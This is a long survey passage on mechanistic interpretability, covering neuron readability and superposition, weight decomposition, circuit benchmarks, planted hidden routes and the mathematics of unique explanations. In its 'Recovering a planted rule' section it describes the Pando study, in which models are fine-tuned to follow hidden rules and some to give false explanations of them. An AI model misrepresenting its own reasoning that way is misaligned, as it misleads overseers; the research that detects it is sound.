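The researchers tested each group of neurons by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all but "state", and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

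The match with Claude is impressive because both the model and the method were different, and a circuit of neurons can't contain a step introduced by a transcoder. But the researchers knew which groups to look for when they picked the 23 neurons, and the diagram leaves out the other 234. The steering tests show that the chosen neurons can redirect the answer, but not how much of the normal answer depends on them.

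A broader test covered all 50 questions in the dataset. The researchers could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases by changing the activation of just one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23. So at least one neuron plays a similar role across many prompts.

### What a neuron adds

Descriptions of neurons usually cover what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, instead examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream, using the Jacobian lens to translate its output into words. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a question about the author of the Gospel of John. The neuron adds "John" on both prompts, although its inputs seem unrelated. Its automatic description doesn't mention the name.

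Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This makes the old objection much weaker, at least for a neuron's outputs. A researcher still has to explain why the neuron became active, and a password cracker and a Gospel are different inputs that reach it by different routes. The lens can also miss an effect that favours no particular word, as can the output scores of SAE features.

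They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This makes pathways easier to follow, because researchers can compare "Texas" in layer 6 with "Texas" in layer 21 without a separate dictionary for each layer.

Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that the model recalls facts through several interpretable paths. Removing any one path may leave the answer unchanged, so it is easier to interpret how the model recalls such a fact than to isolate the pathway responsible.

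Researchers can also use individual neurons without tracing a pathway through them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword searches but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

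### The dispute over superposition

If individual neurons are this readable, the argument for sparse autoencoders should be re-examined, since it rests on superposition. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that respond to several things. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the neuron that responds to both cats and cars famous.

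The essay offers a different explanation, which Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. In this account, a neuron starts by detecting one feature and extends to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the network had combined unrelated things at random.

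Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model in *Zoom In*. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent are interpretable in a model of the same size, trained on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture. *Zoom In* had also described a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it for later use. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, so the network wasn't storing a car there.

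For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

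Cammarata warns against taking the new figures too literally, because they depend on what counts as one job for a neuron and on how many weak activations a researcher includes. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, also activates weakly for red campaign hats and his associates. Someone looking for a link between two topics can usually find one, so the figures would mean more if raters had also judged arbitrary mixtures of neurons without knowing which were which.

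The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition is only one possible reason for a neuron to respond to unrelated features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but nothing is in superposition, because the features are at right angles and don't outnumber the neurons. A rotation would separate the features.

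Conversely, readable neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that compression is much more necessary in the stream. The greater need is plausible in Llama 3.1 8B, where more than 450,000 neurons across 32 layers all write to a stream with 4,096 entries.

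Other researchers still consider neurons a poor basis for explanations. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) hold in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the main directions along which activations vary in the image classifier AlexNet gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. AlexNet dates from 2012, so this result fits Cammarata's view that older architectures produced messier neurons, and it is weak evidence about current language models.

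### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tests the claim more systematically. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts.

Researchers defined a neuron's functions by its circuits rather than by topic. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later ones used it, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

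Research agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because the comparison text is random, so a vague description such as "American places" would often be enough to pick out the Colorado passages.

A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, token by token. This undid 73 per cent of the damage from ablating the neuron, counting only damage the method could have undone. The result is better evidence because it measures whether the description captures what the model uses. The paper also includes random directions as a baseline, which is the right comparison because neurons would not be special if descriptions of random directions worked as well.

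Tigges and colleagues also found that most weak activations contribute little to the model's predictions. When they kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

### How many neurons a model needs

The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) responded to that figure in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Goodfire's test had left untouched the model's shared expert, which processes every token. Goodfire's rule kept about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons, counting those in the shared expert. If the rule had ranked all of those neurons together, 12 per cent would have been enough.

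The reply's main result comes from 23 open models. For each, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Among ordinary models without experts, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
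| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are consistent with the circuit of 200 neurons for verb agreement. That circuit only had to preserve a preference for one verb over another, and the researchers set the other neurons to their averages, which keeps whatever the sentences have in common. Keeping all of a model's predictions nearly intact is much harder. But the difference shows how narrow a behaviour has to be for a few hundred neurons to be enough, and refusing a request is much broader than choosing between "is" and "are".

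The reply also raises a doubt about whether neurons inside experts are as specialised as they look. An expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it, so if one receives mostly numbers, its neurons will look specialised in numbers whatever they compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens as when the router did. The model Goodfire tested may be different, because its routing depends much less on which token it is handling. None of this shows whether 90 per cent of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

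Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), objects in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the results depend on the texts used to obtain them. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on nonsense, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, or on attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. The post proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. This standard is fair for refusal, because the interesting cases are those where a request's wording gives little hint of what the model will do.

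### From readable neurons to a pathway

Even if the optimistic estimates are right and nearly every neuron can be described in a sentence, tracing a pathway also requires interpreting the connections between neurons, which is harder. The direct connection from neuron j to the gate of a later neuron k has a fixed strength, gₖ · wⱼ, which can be computed from the weights. The connection's effect still varies from prompt to prompt because neuron k multiplies the gate by its other reading.

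Many of these connections may also be accidents. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is useless or harmful to the model and exists only because everything passes through the same narrow stream. Two random directions in a stream with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in size. If 10,000 active neurons each had a connection of that strength to some later neuron, with random signs, together they would typically shift its input by about 100/64, or 1.6, which is more than one genuine connection of strength 1 would. Turner and colleagues stress that the problem would remain even with a perfect set of features. They study it in a one-layer model, scoring each connection by how much it affects the output and whether the effect helps.

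The neurons involved also change from one prompt to the next, as Li and Subramani found. In the city–state–capital circuit, the steps from city to state to capital might be the same for Dallas and Oakland even if different neurons carry them out, so a single account could still explain both prompts. Researchers could test each step on every prompt by predicting what happens when they suppress the neurons that carry it out.

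Such an account would be useful, but it would describe a pathway of roles, and the exact parts that fill them would have to be identified separately for each prompt. It also requires knowing the roles in advance. They are obvious from a question about state capitals, but finding them is most of the work in studying refusal or fear.

### Decomposing the weights

Neurons don't solve the problem of attention, and a mechanism may not respect the boundaries between neurons at all. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore divide up the model's weights. Their method, called VPD, writes each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces plus a remainder:

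W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. The pieces and the remainder add up to the model's actual weights, so unlike a transcoder, they are not a substitute model. The aim of training is to divide the weights so that each token requires as few pieces as possible and the others can be removed without harming the model's output.

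Whether supposedly unused pieces can be removed without harm depends on which ones are removed together. Suppose 100 such pieces each shift the output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Removing all 100 has no effect, and removing a random half typically shifts the output by about 0.5, but removing only the 50 that push it up lowers it by 5. An earlier version of the method removed random combinations of pieces, whereas VPD searches for the most damaging combinations.

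This strictness lets researchers combine explanations of many prompts. If the explanation of one prompt holds whatever happens to the pieces it doesn't use, adding other explanations won't invalidate it. Attribution graphs don't guarantee that explanations can be combined this way.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Under standard training, VPD balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders did. Its pieces were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoders and less prone to splitting one concept into several. Linsefors, who took part in the work, notes that VPD found fewer working pieces in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. One would expect more pieces than neurons if the model had packed extra mechanisms into its neurons by superposition.

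The method also divides up attention. A head compares two tokens i and j by applying one table of weights to each. Leaving out position and normalisation, and writing the pieces of the first table as uₐvₐᵀ and those of the second as u_b v_bᵀ, the attention score is the sum over all pairs a and b of

(vₐ · xᵢ) (uₐ · u_b) (v_b · xⱼ)

One such pair detects "it" followed by a form of "to be". Most of the pieces in attention layers span several heads, so ablating one head at a time would have removed only part of each. The team also traced how the model chooses "his" or "her" and how it closes brackets.

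This is substantial evidence that weight decomposition can work on a language model, but the model has less than a hundredth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B. Even a perfect result on a larger model would not settle whether a pathway is unique. If either of two pieces is enough to produce an answer, a decomposition can mark either one as necessary and the other as unused and pass the same test, as with interchangeable edges in ACDC's circuits.

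## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

Researchers do not know the true pathways in an ordinary language model, so they cannot check a proposed pathway against them. They have therefore built models whose mechanism they know in advance and tested whether interpretability methods find it.

### Building a network around a known circuit

*Tracr* (2023) was an early tool for such tests. It compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. For example, a program might compute the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled model, an MLP block marks each x with a 1, and an attention head averages the marks. The programmer knows what every part of the model does because the compiler sets the weights without any training.

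Compiled models look very little like trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more realistic networks to contain a chosen circuit. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a new transformer. During training, they replaced a component's activation with its value from another input, made the same swap in the program, and penalised the transformer if its output differed from the program's.

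An earlier version of this technique swapped only the components that had been assigned a step, so training could miss other components that affected the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and one component carries 3x. Two other components could add 5x and −5x, and training would never remove them because they would cancel in every test. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also swapping components outside the circuit and penalising any change in the output.

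The collection has 86 models. Of these, 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified indirect object circuit. On the first 16, ACDC was better at finding the true edges than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time. Earlier comparisons, which used circuits found by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two methods. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

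EAP may have failed partly because the researchers trained the models to perfect scores, which left very small gradients, and EAP depends on gradients. Gupta and colleagues also found that some components outside the known circuits affected the output when activations were set to zero instead of swapped. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, though zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

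### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common benchmark with one track for finding circuits and another for finding causal variables. In the circuit track, they measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the method's mismatch is

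∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

and a perfect score is 0. They also trained one model with a known indirect object circuit, which let them check the edges themselves. The measure here is AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random true edge above a random false one.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | Mismatch, GPT-2 | Mismatch, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
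| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The mismatch columns are for the indirect object task. The best method put the true edge first about four times in five, which is useful but far from recovering the exact circuit. Patching each edge individually had the lowest mismatch on GPT-2 but ranked the known edges much worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran this slow method on fewer examples, and that patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many at once.

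Faithfulness also predicted the rest of the ranking poorly. EAP with mean ablation had about ten times the mismatch of EAP-IG on GPT-2, but it found the known edges at least as well as one version of EAP-IG. This comparison rests on a single model with known edges, and random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so gaps of a few hundredths may be noise.

In the causal-variable track, a researcher proposes a step in the model's reasoning and looks for the activations that hold its result. For "17 + 25", the step might be carrying a 1. The researcher then swaps those activations for the ones from "30 + 47", where there is nothing to carry. The model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

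Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directions to make such swaps work, did best overall. When the researchers looked for the position of the right answer to multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B, DAS averaged 77 per cent across layers and reached 93 in the best layer. Selected entries of the activation averaged 63 per cent, and selected SAE features 51. All the methods did badly on the carried 1, scoring at most 44 per cent in Gemma and 65 in Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such step. This track has no answer key, so a low score can mean that the method failed or that the hypothesis was wrong.

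Later entries beat these baselines. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects helped most with circuits, while methods that allow nonlinear features substantially improved results on causal variables.

### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from the disagreement between faithfulness and the answer key and ran a more direct test in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, measuring faithfulness by how closely each circuit matched the model's output probabilities. They then checked which circuit in each pair more often gave the model's own answer on new prompts. Choosing at random would pick the worse circuit about half the time.

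For ten InterpBench models, the pairs were made by replacing some of the known circuit's parts with others. When the rest of the model was filled in with activations from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. When it was filled in with zeros (zero ablation), the range was 8.4 to 70.2 per cent. In one model, when the known circuit was compared with altered versions under zero ablation, the higher-scoring circuit was the wrong choice 72 per cent of the time and agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often.

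The problem also affects circuits that people would find in practice. On four tasks in pretrained language models, the worse of two circuits from the same discovery method had the higher faithfulness score in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, even when the replacement activations came from other prompts. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the replacement activations, which give the remaining parts of the model unusual inputs. Restoring some of the original activations corrected 96 of the 100 wrong choices they selected for this test.

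However, they judged which circuit was better by measuring its agreement with the model while patching everything outside the circuit, not by comparing it with the true mechanism. Their test therefore shares some of the distortion they object to. The results argue strongly against zero ablation and less strongly against patching.

### Hidden pathways in real models

The DAS scores have another weakness. The method may succeed through a route the model never uses, an illusion that Makelov, Lange and Nanda described. Liu and Chen (2026) made this illusion measurable in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting such routes in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B.

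A planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to an MLP block and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the highest value that u · x reaches on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent in normal use, but an intervention that pushes the activation further can switch it on and change the answer. Running each intervention again with the planted units off shows how much it relied on them.

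Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted routes. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When the planted routes pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on this task got most of their effect from those routes. On verb agreement, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen. A subtler kind of route spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its normal range. DAS used this kind less often on the pronoun task, in 6 to 25 per cent of successes.

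On the pronoun task, two common measures of how unusual a patched activation is did worse than chance at spotting such cases. Liu and Chen instead hold later neurons within their normal range and measure how much of the answer's lead disappears. This method ranked a false success above a genuine one 82 to 100 per cent of the time for the more visible routes, but only 39 to 70 per cent of the time for the subtler routes in the three larger models. On GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers while training DAS cut the share of pronoun successes that relied on the more visible routes from nearly all to under 5 per cent.

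In models without planted routes, at most 0.8 per cent of successes from ordinary patching and DAS showed the warning sign. This is good evidence that the more visible kind of route is rare on these simple tasks. It is little evidence about the subtler kind, because the same check caught at most 2.6 per cent of those when Liu and Chen planted them. In Qwen, however, about 30 per cent of DAS's successes on verb agreement looked suspicious when Liu and Chen barred it from the most obvious directions.

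### Recovering a planted rule

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a model to test whether interpretability reveals anything they could not learn by questioning the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each fine-tuned to follow its own hidden rule. Each model received ten facts, for example about a car, and answered yes or no according to a decision tree that used one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation.

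GPT-5.1 then received ten of a fine-tuned model's answers, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and had to work out the rule. Another language model applied the rule GPT-5.1 proposed to new cases. The table shows how often the resulting predictions matched the fine-tuned model's answers.

| Information beyond the ten answers | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
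| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Only the gradient methods helped reliably, and asking the model worked better when the model was truthful. RelP's advantage was clearer when Zhong and colleagues scored only whether the proposed rule named the right facts. In models without explanations, the F1 score was 78 per cent with RelP and 62 per cent without any tool. Exact thresholds were harder to recover. When the rule had four facts, every method's predictions were right only 57 to 61 per cent of the time.

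To find out why the other tools failed, the researchers looked at the scores each tool gave to facts about cars. Whether a fact was part of the rule explained 56 per cent of the variation in RelP's scores, but at most about 2 per cent for the SAE scores and the logit lens. Several of these scores mostly reflected which fact was being scored, such as the car's colour, regardless of whether the model used it.

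This result is discouraging for SAEs and circuit tracing, but it doesn't directly test whether they can locate a mechanism. The answer key lists the facts in the rule, not the parts of the network that apply it, and RelP did well by tracing the answer back to the input. The study also used existing SAEs and transcoders for Gemma, so they may have missed whatever the fine-tuning added.

### Circuits small enough to check by hand

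Another approach is to let training determine the mechanism but make the model simple enough to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

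"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" studies models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. It uses 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and searches for the smallest circuit that can do each task when the activations outside the circuit are held at their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

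One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer attends to the token where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value from there. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, few enough for a person to inspect them all.

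A circuit for closing nested lists passed a harder test by correctly predicting a mistake. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

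Gao and colleagues picked three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day per circuit. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model sparser without making it larger worsens its predictions, and the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect such models will ever match the strongest ordinary ones.

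They therefore tried to explain an ordinary model using a sparse one, which they trained alongside translators that convert activations between the two models. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating that change into the ordinary model's activations sharply raised the probability that the ordinary model would output a single quotation mark. A similar attempt on another task had a weaker effect.

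Follow-ups in 2026 disagree about how much the sparse circuits explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, which was not true of ordinary models. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reproduced the main results but argued that the circuits do not reflect the model's true computations.

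The search is for a small circuit that does the task well, but the full model may use a different one. Gao and colleagues found that removing their circuits badly damaged performance. They concede, however, that the circuits would not fully pass a stricter test, which replaces the other parts of the model with values from real text instead of averages.

Models may also have to be sparse during training. When *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from an image model that was already trained, the remaining weights were more modular, but the circuits for recognising each class were no smaller and overlapped just as much.

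### What artificial models leave out

The backup heads in GPT-2 show why success on these models may not carry over to larger ones. InterpBench excludes such backups by design. If one restored the answer after a swap, the output would no longer match the program's, and training would penalise it. Each InterpBench model also does only one task, so no component has to serve several tasks. The positive control in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* was also an easier test than a real model, because its two mechanisms relied on different kinds of component.

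Making a test even slightly more realistic can change its result. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs recovered the features in artificial activations almost perfectly when all the features were equally common, but not when some were much more common than others.

The sparse models have some of the same complications. In the circuit for nested lists, two attention layers wrote nearly the same signal, so the researchers removed one and strengthened the other to simplify the diagram. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

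Experiments on pretrained models preserve the redundancy and mixed roles of the models' components, but researchers have ground truth only for the mechanisms they added. Liu and Chen can tell when an intervention uses a planted route, but they have no ground truth for the route Qwen itself uses to choose between "he" and "she".

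## Mathematical results on whether an explanation is unique

Researchers don't know the true pathways in an ordinary language model, so they can only check whether a proposed pathway passes their tests. Whether a different explanation could pass the same tests is partly a mathematical question.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Joshi and colleagues apply this idea to interpretability using equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart with the available measurements and interventions. A quantity is identifiable up to an equivalence class if the evidence shows which class is right, but not which hypothesis within it. Some classes are harmless, such as a set of SAEs that differ only in how they number their features. A class that contained both "the model refuses because it recognises harm"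 and "the model refuses because it recognises certain words" would be a serious problem.

Exclusive or (XOR) is a small example. It outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both", or it could check for "only A" and "only B" separately and then combine the results.

| A | B | A or B | Both | Only A | Only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
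| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods always give the same output, so nobody can tell from a network's inputs and outputs alone which one it uses. Their intermediate results differ, so looking inside the network ought to show which it is.

### Causal abstraction

To test this, researchers need an exact definition of what it means for a network to use a particular method. Geiger and colleagues provide one in *Causal Abstraction*. They treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models, in which each variable has a rule for computing it from others. A mapping then gives each variable in the algorithm its own group of parts in the network and translates the activations of those parts into values of the variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every change i that the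 mapping covers,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

where τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms and ω does the same for the change.

In their main example, a network sees two pairs of shapes and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the results. Given two circles on the left and a triangle and a square on the right, the answer is "no" because only the left pair matches. The researcher then runs the network on another input whose right pair does match, and copies the activations that the mapping assigns to "the right pair matches" into the first run. If the algorithm describes the network, the answer should change to "yes".

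Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. The causal-variable track of *MIB* also uses it. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand, and the algorithm correctly predicted the outcome of every possible swap in it, including more than 500,000 that replaced both intermediate results at once.

The weights of a network trained on the same task had no obvious structure, but distributed alignment search (DAS) found a rotation of the activations under which the algorithm fitted the network. Whether an algorithm fits depends on which kinds of mapping between it and the network the researcher allows.

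### Counting the explanations of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search through the possible explanations systematically. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the neuron's activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

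They also tried the reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Of the 56 XOR formulas they considered possible in a network of this depth, they tested two by hand. Both passed every interchange intervention, under a total of 159 different mappings to the network. Even though they had full access to the network, they could not tell from these tests which formula it used.

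These totals probably overstate the number of substantially different explanations, because two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one unnecessary connection. Méloux and colleagues also applied the tests for circuits and the tests for algorithms separately, so fewer explanations might pass both. But the ambiguity is real when two formulas have different intermediate steps. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and the researchers question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

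As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training a network to compute several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. A language model is far larger than these networks and also has to perform far more tasks, and the experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

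The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. This suggests that realistic data do not remove the ambiguity, but it is little evidence about wide layers, because the layers they searched had only three neurons each.

### When any algorithm fits any network

In these experiments, each group of neurons could stand for only one variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the mapping to be arbitrarily complex. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, and that the match is perfect for all interchange interventions.

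For example, a mapping can make a layer appear to compute XOR when later layers do so. Suppose a layer has two neurons that hold the binary values A and B, and later layers work out whether A and B differ. Someone could claim that this layer has already made the comparison by relabelling each activation (A, B) as (D, B), where D is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. The relabelling loses no information, because D and B determine A.

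For the input (1, 0), D is 1. If the researcher replaces it with D = 0 from an input where A and B match, the relabelled activation changes from (1, 0) to (0, 0). This translates back to A = 0 and B = 0, so the network outputs 0, as the false claim predicts. Every other swap also produces the predicted output. The false claim passes the test because the mapping, rather than the layer, compares A and B.

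The theorem makes a similar trick possible in general. It assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer retains all the information about the input
- at every layer, there is some activation that would lead to each possible output
- the network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables
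- the network performs the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost surely satisfy the assumption about retaining information. The assumption about reaching every output can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

A more important limitation is that the theorem proves only that a suitable mapping exists. Constructing the mapping requires complete information about the network and its activations, which the researchers describe as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

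Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that people can find such mappings in at least some cases. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of identifying the indirect object. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, the swaps gave the predicted answers perfectly, even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these models because it assumes that the network can do the task.

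The flexible mapping failed, however, when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in its training data. In a version of the task with two pairs of objects, it reached only about 50 per cent accuracy for an algorithm that begins by copying the first object. The researchers attribute this to the mapping's limited capacity. Matching an arbitrary algorithm may therefore be difficult in practice.

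Linear mappings gave more sensible results. In the largest Pythia model, their accuracy rose during training roughly in line with the model's own ability, and approached 100 per cent only at the end. A linear mapping can only add up the entries of an activation in fixed proportions, so it cannot compute D from A and B, and the network has to do more of the computation itself.

But requiring a linear mapping assumes that the model stores its concepts linearly. If it stores some of them nonlinearly, a linear mapping may miss them, while an unrestricted one can find almost anything. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They found the linear results more convincing but could not give a formal reason to prefer them.

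A linear mapping does not guarantee a unique explanation either. The usual form of DAS is linear, yet in Liu and Chen's experiments it often succeeded through planted routes that the model did not normally use.

### Matching a network and explaining it

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago. They argued that if a theory of computation allows any mapping between physical and computational states, far too many physical systems count as running far too many programs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this argument to Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

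They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that matches it under some mapping. A researcher can use even a contrived mapping to change the network's output in the ways the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because people usually want to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further training.

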